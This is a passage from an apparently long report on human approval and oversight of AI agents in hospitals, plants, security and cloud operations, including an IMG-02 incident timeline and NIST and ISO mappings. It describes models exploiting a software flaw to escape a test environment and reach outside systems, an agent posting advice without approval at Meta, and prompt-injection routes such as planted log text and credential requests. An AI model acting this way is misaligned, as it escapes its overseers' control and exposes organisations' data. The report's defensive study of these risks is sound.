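The simplest rollback is an opposite command, such as `restore_connection`. If no opposite command exists, staff can restore a saved copy of the earlier state, such as a previous settings file. If neither is possible, they have to compensate for the effect with a new action, such as a refund or a correction.

Each method can fail. Restoring a saved copy also removes any useful changes made since it was saved, so restoring Monday's firewall settings on Wednesday undoes Tuesday's repairs. Terraform can recreate a deleted database from an earlier configuration, but the data is lost unless someone kept a backup. Closing a mistaken GitHub issue doesn't recall the notification emails, and no command can take back files that an intruder has copied.

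An undo command is itself an action and can do harm. Reconnecting IMG-02 would let the intruder back in, and if the script reconnected the server whenever a check failed, the intruder could regain access by making a check fail. The hospital therefore lets the script undo its work automatically only within a minute of acting, and only if it cut off the wrong machine or a theatre opened a scan in the last second before the isolation. After that, reconnecting IMG-02 needs its own approval.

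### The night of the IMG-02 alarm

At 02:55 the AI submits two records, one to block the outside address and one to isolate IMG-02. The server is sending out about 1 GB a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:55:00 | The AI submits both records, and the verifier confirms the evidence. |
| 02:55:03 | The gate allows the block, and a script applies it at the firewall. The transfer stops. The workflow pages the radiology clinician about the isolation. |
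| 03:00:00 | The clinician is still phoning the theatres, so the workflow also pages the senior clinician. |
| 03:01:00 | IMG-02 starts sending to a second address. A medical equipment supplier uses that address too, so the gate denies a block. |
| 03:05:00 | Both theatres have saved the scans they need and closed their sessions. The clinician approves the isolation on a phone, using a security key. |
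| 03:05:02 | The gate evaluates the rules again and issues approval 7316. |
| 03:05:04 | The script checks the approval and obtains a login. It then finds that one theatre has reopened a scan, so it cancels the approval and gives up the login. |
| 03:09:00 | The theatre has closed the scan. The clinician approves again, and the gate issues approval 7317. |
| 03:09:03 | The script repeats its checks with a new login, marks the approval as used and isolates IMG-02. |
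| 03:09:05 | The switch confirms the isolation, and the firewall sees no more traffic from IMG-02. The script gives up the login and closes the record. |
| 04:00:00 | A nightly job that collects scans from IMG-02 fails. The dry run had missed it because its connection was idle. The analyst adds this to the log. |
| 11:40:00 | Technicians have rebuilt the server. The clinician and the head of security approve `restore_connection`, and the script reconnects IMG-02. |

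The script's refusal at 03:05 delayed the isolation by four minutes, during which about 4 GB more data left the hospital. But it kept a surgeon from losing a scan that the clinician had believed nobody was using. The clinician could have approved the isolation without the condition about open scans, and the script would then have cut the surgeon off.

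## How the separation works in four kinds of deployment

IMG-02 went offline 14 minutes after the AI's alarm, which gave a clinician time to phone two operating theatres. In other settings, the reviewer may have a month to decide, or may have to decide while a website is failing. The person or program that carries out the approved action also varies, and in cloud operations it is often the AI itself.

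| Setting | What the AI reads | What it may propose | Who authorises | Who executes | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial maintenance | Sensor readings and maintenance records | Repairing or replacing a machine | Whoever approves other changes to the plant | Maintenance staff | Days or weeks |
| Security operations | Alerts, login records and network logs | Closing an alert, isolating a machine | An analyst, a specialist or a written rule | A script with its own credentials | Minutes |
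| Cloud operations | Logs, settings, recent changes and source code | Restarting a service, changing a network route | An operator, or nobody in autonomous mode | Usually the AI | Minutes |
| Clinical decision support | The patient's record | A diagnosis, test or drug | A clinician | Clinicians, nurses and pharmacists | Seconds to days |

### Industrial plants

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. A wrong command to this equipment can injure people. CISA's December 2025 guidance, written with Australia's ASD and other partners, describes an AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The AI has read-only access to the plant's data and recommends when to take machines out of service.

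CISA suggests putting such recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, in which staff assess, approve and schedule changes to equipment. The people who judge an engineer's proposal to replace a bearing then also judge the AI's proposals, so the plant doesn't need a separate approval route for the AI.

In CISA's fictional assessment of a generator, the goal is to detect likely failures 30 days ahead, whereas the IMG-02 record expired after 30 minutes. With a month available, an engineer can measure the generator's vibration and compare it with the AI's prediction. Waiting for that check has almost no downside, so the plant would gain very little by letting the AI act alone. The main risk CISA lists is replacing equipment too early. The fictional company's targets are to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, but the guidance includes no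 measured results.

A missed failure is harder to deal with because it produces no recommendation for anyone to review. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on an AI can overlook safety information the AI missed and lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. A plant should therefore keep some scheduled inspections even when the AI reports no problems.

CISA also recommends monitoring the AI's predictions with statistical process control, a method that flags values outside the usual range. If the AI normally predicts two hours of downtime a month for a pump and suddenly predicts 40, engineers can look for a faulty sensor before scheduling maintenance. Plants should set thresholds at which they stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual work.

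CISA is stricter about language models, concluding that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can invent plausible but false information. They can still do useful work, such as summarising maintenance records. According to CISA, language models typically run on a company's business networks, sometimes using data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment.

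Some safety decisions can't wait for a person. If a turbine spins too fast, a conventional safety system shuts it down using fixed logic that engineers have tested. Speed is a weak reason to give a language model control of a plant, because more predictable automation already handles the fastest decisions. CISA also advises caution where an AI directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

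Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant comes closest to a measured result, but the simulation's clock stopped during the checks, so the trial doesn't show whether the checks would have been fast enough. The NSA (2025), one of CISA's partners, advises plants to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### Security operations

In the second setting, security teams use AI for triage, sorting alerts into those to close, those to investigate and those that need containment, such as isolating a machine. The hospital's AI belongs to this setting.

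Containment gets most of the attention because it interrupts people's work. Closing an alert changes no machine, but it can end the only investigation that would have found an intruder. The language model in Canale's simulation discarded many real attacks along with the false alarms, and requiring approval for every isolation would not have caught any of those attacks.

Security teams should therefore treat closing an alert as an action with its own rule. The hospital could let the AI close low-risk alerts, have an analyst recheck a sample each day, and send alerts about clinical servers to a person regardless of what the AI recommends, as Canale did with the riskiest alerts.

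In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice prompted by an OpenAI test of several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. To get the test's solution, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, used it to help them reach the internet, and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

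The incident shows that an AI without a password for the network switch can still isolate a server if it exploits a flaw in software that has one. The hospital's AI has only three narrow tools and can't run its own code, so it has far fewer ways to look for such flaws than the models in OpenAI's test. Even so, the hospital should promptly patch the log store, the inventory and the recommendation queue, because these accept input from the AI. The hospital should also raise an alarm if the AI's machine tries to connect to anything else.

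The Directorate still thinks AI agents could be a powerful aid to defenders. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses, give agents only the permissions they need, require human approval for high-impact actions, and expand autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It doesn't define how much assurance is enough, so each organisation has to decide.

### Cloud operations

Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents that investigate faults in their cloud services. Amazon's is AWS Ops Agent, formerly called AWS DevOps Agent. Microsoft's is Azure SRE Agent, where SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

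#### AWS Ops Agent

According to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026), when a firewall blocks legitimate traffic, AWS's AI agent reads firewall and traffic logs, network routes, firewall rules and recent configuration changes. It identifies a likely cause and presents a plan for review. When customers turn the agent on from the AWS support console, AWS creates a default role that limits it to read-only investigation.

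Since August 2026, customers have also been able to let the agent make changes. AWS's *What's new* describes these "directed actions" as off by default. To turn them on, an administrator must register a second role and enable a setting. The agent then proposes an operation, its target and how to roll it back, and AWS says nothing runs until an operator approves.

The default policy for that second role is very broad. The text of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows almost every action on every resource, apart from services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. The protection comes from what happens after approval. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes AWS's explanation that the role is only a ceiling. For each approved action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, which limits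 them to that operation and its target. An action must be allowed by both the role and the session policy:

$$\text{effective permissions} = \text{role} \cap \text{session policy}$$

The session policy can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains. The agent also will not delete resources such as servers and databases, even if the role allows it and the operator approves. Operators have to delete them with their own credentials, so the agent is still recommend-only for deletions.

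Takayama tried this on two deliberately broken networks. In the first, a missing rule blocked access to a database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but could not do so because that operation wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, a missing network route had cut off an application. Takayama approved the repair, and the agent added the route and restored the service. The two trials show that the controls exist, but not how reliable they are.

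This design resembles the hospital's approval 7316, which also covered one action on one target. The main difference is that AWS gives the temporary credentials to the agent, while the hospital gives them to a separate script. AWS also says the agent composes the session policy. If the language model does this, rather than fixed software around it, a planted instruction could influence the limits as well as the proposal. The list of supported operations would then be an important backstop.

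#### Azure SRE Agent

An administrator who sets up Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent chooses between two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. A Reader agent can't restart a server with its own permissions, but the name "Reader" is slightly misleading. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* lists a role that agents at both levels receive, which lets them acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings.

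A Reader agent can also ask to borrow an administrator's permissions for an operation, after which it gives them up. Only certain administrators can approve the request. This is convenient during an outage, but an attacker who plants text in a log needs only to get the agent to make a request that a hurried administrator will approve. The agent would then be a confused deputy, using the administrator's access on the attacker's behalf.

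A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent needs approval. In Review mode, the agent asks before changing Azure infrastructure, and in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* calls Review the default, which is true for the agent as a whole. But a new incident response plan or scheduled task defaults to Autonomous, and that setting overrides the agent's. An administrator who has seen "Review" on the main settings page could therefore create a plan that lets the agent act without approval.

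Another limit of review mode is that the approve and deny buttons appear only for infrastructure operations. The agent can send an email, post a message or query an outside data source without approval unless the customer adds other controls. The EchoLeak attack needed only an outgoing message to leak private data, so an organisation that handles sensitive logs should add those controls before connecting the agent to email.

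| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to infrastructure | Off until an administrator enables them | Depend on the permission level and mode |
| Approval | Required for every change | Required in Review mode, not in Autonomous mode |
| Credentials for a change | Temporary, limited to the approved operation | The agent's own, or borrowed from an administrator |
| Range of operations | A list that AWS maintains, without deletions of resources | Any Azure command that its permissions allow |

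#### Results so far

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk by AWS staff, reports that the agent found the root cause in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 of Amazon's own incidents, which means it failed in about 140 of every 1,000. Newer versions may do better, but customers' systems may be less familiar to the agent than Amazon's. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad fix.

Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 of its agents internally, and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and save over 20,000 engineering hours a month. These figures show heavy use but don't include an error rate.

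In a demonstration on Microsoft's community site, a web application failed because somebody had disabled public access to its database. The agent diagnosed this, turned public access back on and added a firewall rule, with "just approval clicks" from the person in charge, and the application recovered. In a real company, though, a security team might have disabled public access on purpose. The reviewer would need to find out who changed the setting and why, and the logs might not contain the reason.

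### Clinical decision support

Software that advises clinicians might read a patient's record and recommend an antibiotic. A doctor decides whether to prescribe it, a pharmacist may check the dose, and a nurse gives the drug. This separation is stronger than a single approval because the pharmacist and the nurse can each stop a mistake that the doctor missed.

US law gives developers a reason to keep such software advisory. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device, so its developers don't need to go through device regulation. The software must meet four conditions:

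1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

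The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. An AI does not qualify for an exemption just because it only gives advice. One that analyses the scans on IMG-02 and shows a radiologist where there may be a tumour fails the first condition, even if it cannot order treatment.

The fourth condition is closest to this report's idea of a checkable recommendation. For the antibiotic, the software could show the patient's allergies, kidney function and test results, along with the treatment guideline it applied. It should also explain in plain language how it works, which patients its developers tested it on, and what information is missing. A doctor could then reach their own conclusion without trusting the software, which a score of 0.85 alone would not allow.

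The FDA also generally treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a clinician who has to act immediately is unlikely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Under its 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers only one option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

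The test is whether a clinician can review the advice, which doesn't guarantee that they will. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had the full written cases and still did worse with flawed advice. Software could meet all four conditions and still mislead many of its users, so planted tests are useful whether or not the FDA regulates the product.

### Advice that exposed data at Meta

In March 2026 an AI agent's advice led to a serious security incident at Meta. According to The Information, which saw an incident report and internal messages, an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer there without approval.

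An employee then acted on the advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that this exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who had no permission to see it. The exposure included user data and lasted nearly two hours, according to *Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and added that "no user data was mishandled".

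The agent exceeded its role by posting its answer, which a recommend-only system could have prevented by saving the answer as a draft for the engineer. But it was a person who opened the data to others, using their own access, so headlines about a "rogue" agent fit only the first half of these events. The result could have been the same if the engineer had read the draft, found it convincing and posted it personally.

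A check on the change itself would have been more useful. A policy gate could have required the data owner's approval for any change that gave more people access to user data. A dry run could have listed who would gain access. Both checks work equally well whether the idea came from an AI, a colleague or an old manual, so an organisation should put its checkpoint in front of the risky action and not only in front of the AI.

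The Meta case shows that an AI can contribute to a serious incident without making the damaging change itself. It is not evidence of how often people follow harmful advice, because harmless or correctly rejected answers would never make the news.

### The pressure to let the AI act

Amazon's agent changed quickly in 2026. In June, AWS told customers that the agent's tools could not change any resources, except to open tickets and support cases, and described this as protection against prompt injection. AWS added directed actions in August. AWS's *Document history* records that in November the company expanded the actions the agent could take in outside services such as GitHub and ServiceNow. In December, it published instructions for running a whole repair plan one stage at a time, stopping the plan, and rolling back changes.

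Each step has a reasonable justification. If an agent has found the missing network route and an operator agrees with the repair, making the operator type the command wastes time and risks a typing error. But the restriction AWS once offered as a defence no longer applies to customers who enable actions. They now rely on the operator's attention, the list of operations and the session policy.

Companies also face pressure to remove the operator. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued at Amazon's conference in December that many companies limit agents' usefulness by still approving their actions one at a time. TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026) quotes him as warning that companies will use agents they can't trust only for "small, constrained tasks". AWS sells both agents and tools for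 controlling them, so it benefits if customers accept this argument.

#### What a slow approval costs

The argument still has some force, and the hospital's review formula can show how much. Suppose an outage costs a company $1,000 a minute and an operator takes five minutes to approve a repair. A correct repair then loses $5,000 in value while it waits. Suppose also that 14 per cent of repairs are wrong, to match the failure rate in AWS's talk, and keep the hospital's other figures. A review is worthwhile only if a wrong repair costs more than about $50,000:

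$$0.14 \times 0.6 \times L > 40 + 0.86 \times 0.05 \times 2{,}000 + 0.86 \times 0.95 \times 5{,}000$$

Restarting a slow application falls far below that threshold. In Microsoft's example, a restart causes 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, so an unnecessary restart would cost this company at most $1,000. Opening a database to the public could cost millions if it exposes customers' records, so that action should still wait for a person.

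The company can also speed up the approval instead of removing it. If the operator answers in one minute, the threshold falls to about $11,000, and reviews become worthwhile for many more actions. Giving the operator a short record with verified evidence, a clear target and a tested undo command could save that time without giving the AI any new permissions.

#### How much experience is enough

Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode, watching the agent for two to four weeks, and switching to Autonomous for patterns that the operator consistently approves. This is too little experience for a risky action. If a trigger fires three times a week, four weeks produce 12 approved proposals. Even if all 12 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 correct proposals in a row, or nearly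 two years at three a week.

Consistent approval is also poor evidence of accuracy, so before switching, the company should check past proposals against what happened. Twelve good results may be enough for an application restart, since a mistake does little harm and is easy to spot. Even 300 might not be enough for a change to who can read a database, because one planted instruction could cause an error that never appeared in ordinary use. Microsoft recommends keeping production incidents and security alerts in Review mode.

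#### Replacing the reviewer with rules

AWS released a service called Greenlight as a public preview in December to address the delay. According to Inside IT, Greenlight derives rules from a company's business processes, security policies and agents' past behaviour, and enforces them outside the agent. It uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to check whether an action obeys a rule.

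TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS's claim that this accuracy lets companies trust agents with "even high-stakes tasks". Logic can prove that an action obeys the rules, but not that the facts the rules rely on are up to date, as with the allergy list on MENU-01. Rules derived from past behaviour may also turn an unexamined habit into official policy.

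MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines runs its agents under human supervision and has built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Such a switch can limit a run of bad actions but can't prevent the first one, so it suits actions that staff can reverse.

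Taking authority back from an AI can be harder than granting it. If an agent repairs the network for two years, the engineers who once did the work may have left or forgotten how. If the company then required human approval again, the people approving repairs might no longer be able to make them. A company that lets an agent act alone should keep some repairs for its engineers and have them practise the rest, so that it can still return the agent to making recommendations.

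## What NIST guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

A hospital that has built all eight steps may still have to show an auditor, an insurer or a regulator that the steps meet a recognised standard, and four documents are relevant. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary list of goals. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, including those on least privilege and separation of duties. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI, and an outside auditor can certify that they follow it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law, but it won't apply for about another year.

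### NIST's framework for managing AI risk

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should be able to show, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers acting on the risks. The framework does not prescribe a method, so the hospital can meet an outcome with software, a written procedure or training.

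GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with an AI and in overseeing it. The hospital meets this with its list of who decides on each action, from a written rule for MENU-01 to two people for erasing a server. But a company that lets its AI isolate servers alone could also meet GOVERN 3.2 by writing down that the AI decides and an engineer watches. An appendix to the framework allows every arrangement from fully manual to fully autonomous, and gives video compression as an example of a use of AI that may need no human oversight.

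Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents the limits of the AI system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions. The hospital's AI has no access to help-desk tickets, the backup schedule or the theatre list, so the hospital should document that the AI may mistake a backup for a theft. The hospital would meet MAP 2.2 without putting this warning on the approval screen, but the warning would do more good there because a clinician paged at 03:00 won't go looking for the document.

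MAP 3.5 comes closest to addressing whether human review works. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes. Defining and documenting an approval step may be quick, but assessing it is harder, and the framework doesn't specify what an assessment must measure or what result is good enough. A hospital that plants false recommendations and counts how many its reviewers catch has clearly assessed its oversight, but one that only checks that every isolation has an approval attached could claim the same.

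Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation has working ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance doesn't fit its intended use, and the people responsible know that the job is theirs. The hospital would cancel the AI's tokens and close its route into the recommendation queue. It would also have to withdraw the records already in the queue, because the gate could still allow a pending one for MENU-01 after the AI has stopped. Switching the AI off also ends its monitoring, so somebody has to read the logs or turn an older detector back on.

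MANAGE 4.1 calls for organizations to carry out a monitoring plan after launch, with ways to collect feedback from users, appeal against or override the AI, respond to incidents, recover from them, handle changes and eventually retire the system. On the night of the IMG-02 alarm, the analyst logged that a 04:00 job had failed because the dry run missed it. That feedback is useful only if somebody corrects the dry run. The plan also needs to handle changes because a new model version may make different mistakes, and the hospital's old catch rates may no longer apply.

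The hospital's planted tests and confidence checks would count towards the Measure function. One of its outcomes, MEASURE 2.6, includes showing that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The framework explicitly leaves the organisation to set that tolerance. If two hospitals each measured a catch rate of 20 per cent, one could accept it and the other could stop using the AI, and both would have followed the framework.

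### The access rules in SP 800-53

None of those outcomes prevents an organisation from giving its AI an administrator's password. For controls that restrict the AI's access, the hospital has to turn to SP 800-53, which lists more than a thousand controls and optional extensions. US federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and other organisations may. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which duties to separate.

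AC-6 applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which is broad enough to include an AI agent. One of its extensions, AC-6(10), requires the system to prevent ordinary users from executing privileged functions. This is the closest the catalogue comes to a rule that an AI may recommend but not act. The hospital tests this restriction by having staff log in as the AI and try to isolate a machine.

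Under AC-5, separation of duties, an organisation identifies the duties that need separating and sets access rights to match. The control refers to the duties of individuals. One of NIST's examples is that the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit logs. An auditor reading AC-5 literally could check that two different employees do these jobs without checking whether the AI can approve its own proposals. The hospital can prevent that by listing "proposing an isolation" and "authorising an isolation" as duties to separate, and naming the AI's account next to the first.

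AU-9 protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Its extensions cover several of the hospital's precautions, including storing records on a separate machine and using cryptography, such as the chain of hashes, to reveal tampering. Another extension requires two people to authorise deleting audit records.

NIST also sorts the controls into baselines for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm. AU-9 is in all three, but AC-5 and AC-6 start at moderate. A hospital that rated its AI as low-impact because it only reads logs could leave out AC-5 and AC-6. It should rate the AI by the harm the isolation script could do if it acted on a false recommendation.

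The extension AC-3(2) requires two people to approve an action such as erasing a server, but no baseline includes it. In its commentary, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate response. The hospital faced the same problem when deciding what happens if nobody answers a page.

### Where NIST's AI documents stood in December 2026

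SP 800-53 is older than today's AI agents, and NIST is writing several documents to cover them. The titles of these documents have changed recently. An executive order of 29 September 2026, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order doesn't require agencies to change documents they had already issued.

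In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a new version was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 3.2 mentions none of these, but it falls under a category about workforce diversity, so its number or heading may change. It is therefore safer for contracts that cite it to quote the wording as well as the number.

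#### Overlays for SP 800-53

An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* will cover five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. By early December it had not announced a public draft of any overlay. The hospital's AI, which picks its own searches as it investigates, would probably fall under the single-agent overlay. Until that overlay exists, the hospital has to work out how AC-5 and AC-6 apply.

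#### Identity and authorisation for agents

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project on how to identify agents and control their access. One possible use case is an agent that analyses security information and will "either take or recommend security actions". The paper puts both kinds of agent in one category and rates the risk as elevated because security data is sensitive, so NIST sees a danger in what an agent can read even if it only recommends actions.

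Booth and colleagues devote most of the paper to questions for the public, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. The hospital faced the first question when its AI tracked an intruder from the imaging server to a radiographer's laptop.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten design tenets based on them. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, people should be involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should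 be unable to alter the record of its actions. The hospital's design fits all of this. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet, and it hasn't yet published its practice guide, which will include worked examples from its own laboratory. The hospital may have to wait for an example like its own, because the demonstration NIST outlined in September is set in software development, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports.

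NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* warns against relying too heavily on human approval. It compares an agent that keeps asking for permission to an attacker who sends a user login prompts until the user taps "approve" to make the prompts stop. NIST calls the result consent fatigue, and the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

The same post describes how a recommend-only system could gain credentials without anyone deciding to grant them. Some agents can ask users for more information during a task, and an agent could use this feature to ask for a password. The hospital's AI can only submit records in a fixed format, but a text field could still contain such a request. The queue should reject any record that asks for a credential, and reviewers should know never to supply one.

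#### The Cyber AI Profile and critical infrastructure

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Cyber AI Profile, applies the institute's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The hospital's monitor falls under the first two because it is a target and also defends the network.

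The draft received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), and NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. NIST had planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

For critical infrastructure, NIST has published only a plan. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), released in April, announces a profile of the AI framework for operators of essential services and invites them to help write it. The profile is to address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions gradually instead of failing all at once. The note's examples of suitable AI include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons for their recommendations and agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously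 within tested guardrails. The finished profile is therefore unlikely to require recommend-only operation in general, although CISA's guidance on operational technology is much more cautious about language models.

NIST also plans to update its incident-response advice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may treat cyberattacks on AI separately from harm caused by malfunction or misuse. This separation would suit the hospital, because needlessly isolating IMG-02 could harm a patient without any security breach. NIST will also examine whether its log-management guidance needs changes for AI.

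### ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the management systems of organisations that develop or use AI. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and regular checks an organisation uses to manage that work. ISO 9001 sets similar requirements for quality management.

An organisation seeking certification has to carry out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives for AI, such as an intruder planting a false log entry. The impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. At the hospital, the people affected include the patient whose surgeon loses a scan and the staff whose logins the AI monitors overnight.

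The organisation then chooses controls to deal with the risks and lists them in a statement of applicability. It must compare its choices with the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A and justify including or leaving out each one. It can also add its own controls. For example, a hospital that buys its model could leave out some of the development controls and add planted tests, which aren't in the annex.

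The Annex A controls that matter most for the hospital's design are these:

- **A.3.2** requires the organisation to define and allocate roles and responsibilities for AI.
- **A.3.3** requires a way to report concerns. An analyst could use it to report that colleagues approve records without reading them. The guidance in Annex B suggests offering anonymity and protecting people from reprisals.
- **A.6.2.6** covers operation and monitoring, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
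- **A.6.2.8** requires the organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the AI is in use.
- **A.9.2 and A.9.3** require documented processes and objectives for responsible use. Annex B suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the AI.
- **A.9.4** requires the organisation to use the AI as intended and in line with its documentation.

#### Why it needs ISO/IEC 27001

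None of the 38 controls specifies what an AI's account may do. A.6.2.8 requires logs but doesn't specify who may delete them. Organisations normally cover these points with ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for managing information security. Its annex has controls on segregation of duties (A.5.3), access rights (A.5.18), privileged access (A.8.2), logging (A.8.15) and clock synchronisation (A.8.17). The last of these would help with the faulty clock that put a backup outside its scheduled time.

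The two standards share the same structure, so an organisation can run them as one system with one set of audits. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 describes combining them, but neither certificate requires the other. A customer who wants assurance about an AI's permissions should therefore ask for both certificates and their statements of applicability.

The Help Net Security opinion piece *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* argues that ISO/IEC 42001 supports registering every agent, reviewing its access regularly and removing it when nobody needs it. The article also recommends always giving an agent less authority than the person it works for. The advice is sensible, but it is the article's application of the standard, and an organisation could be certified without following all of it.

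#### What a certificate shows

ISO writes the standard, and independent certification bodies issue the certificates. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. It shows that auditors found a working management system that met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. The auditors look for evidence that the hospital carried out its assessments, assigned the roles, kept the logs and corrected the problems it found.

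An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that the AI is accurate or that reviewers notice its mistakes. The certificate's scope also matters, because a hospital could certify its use of AI for appointment letters and leave out the network monitor. A certificate held by the company that sold the monitor covers that company's management, not the hospital's use of the product.

### The eight steps compared

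The table lists each step of the hospital's workflow beside the closest provision in each document. "Gap" marks a point where none of the documents has a specific requirement.

| Step | NIST AI framework | SP 800-53 | ISO standards | What the hospital must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | MEASURE 2.7: evaluating security | AC-6: least privilege | 27001 A.5.18: access rights | Which log fields the AI sees, and for how long |
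| Proposing | MAP 2.2: knowledge limits and use of output | SI-10: checking input | 42001 A.9.4: intended use | Which fields a record needs |
| Verifying | MEASURE 2.5: validity and reliability | SI-10: checking input | 42001 A.6.2.4: verification and validation | Gap: tracing each recommendation to its evidence |
| Applying the rules | MAP 1.5: risk tolerance | AC-3: enforcing access | 27001 A.8.3: restricting access to information | What the rules allow |
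| Escalating | GOVERN 3.2: human and AI roles | AC-3(2): two-person approval, optional | 42001 A.3.2: roles | Gap: the threshold for escalation and the deadline for a reply |
| Reviewing | MAP 3.5: human oversight | AC-5: separation of duties | 42001 A.9.3: objectives for responsible use | Gap: the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch |
| Executing | MANAGE 2.4: disengaging the AI | AC-6: least privilege | 27001 A.8.2: privileged access | How to tie an approval to one action |
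| Recording | MANAGE 4.1: monitoring and override | AU-9: protecting audit records | 42001 A.6.2.8: event logs; 27001 A.8.15: logging | How long to keep the logs |

The match is closest for reading, executing and recording, where long-established security controls apply to an AI's account much as they do to any other. It is weakest where a person must judge a particular recommendation. MEASURE 2.5 and A.6.2.4, for example, concern whether the system as a whole works, and an AI could pass such a test and still be wrong about IMG-02.

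### Paper compliance and the case for flexibility

Critics of this kind of framework object that an organisation can comply on paper. A hospital whose night analyst approves everything within seconds could still fill in every row of the table, with a policy that defines the analyst's role, a documented oversight process, separate accounts for proposing and approving, and a complete log.

An audit might not expose the analyst. Suppose an auditor goes beyond checking that approvals exist, and investigates 25 of them to see whether they were right. If 2 per cent of the AI's recommendations are wrong and the analyst catches almost none, about 2 per cent of the approvals are wrong too. The chance that the auditor's sample contains no wrong approvals is

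$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

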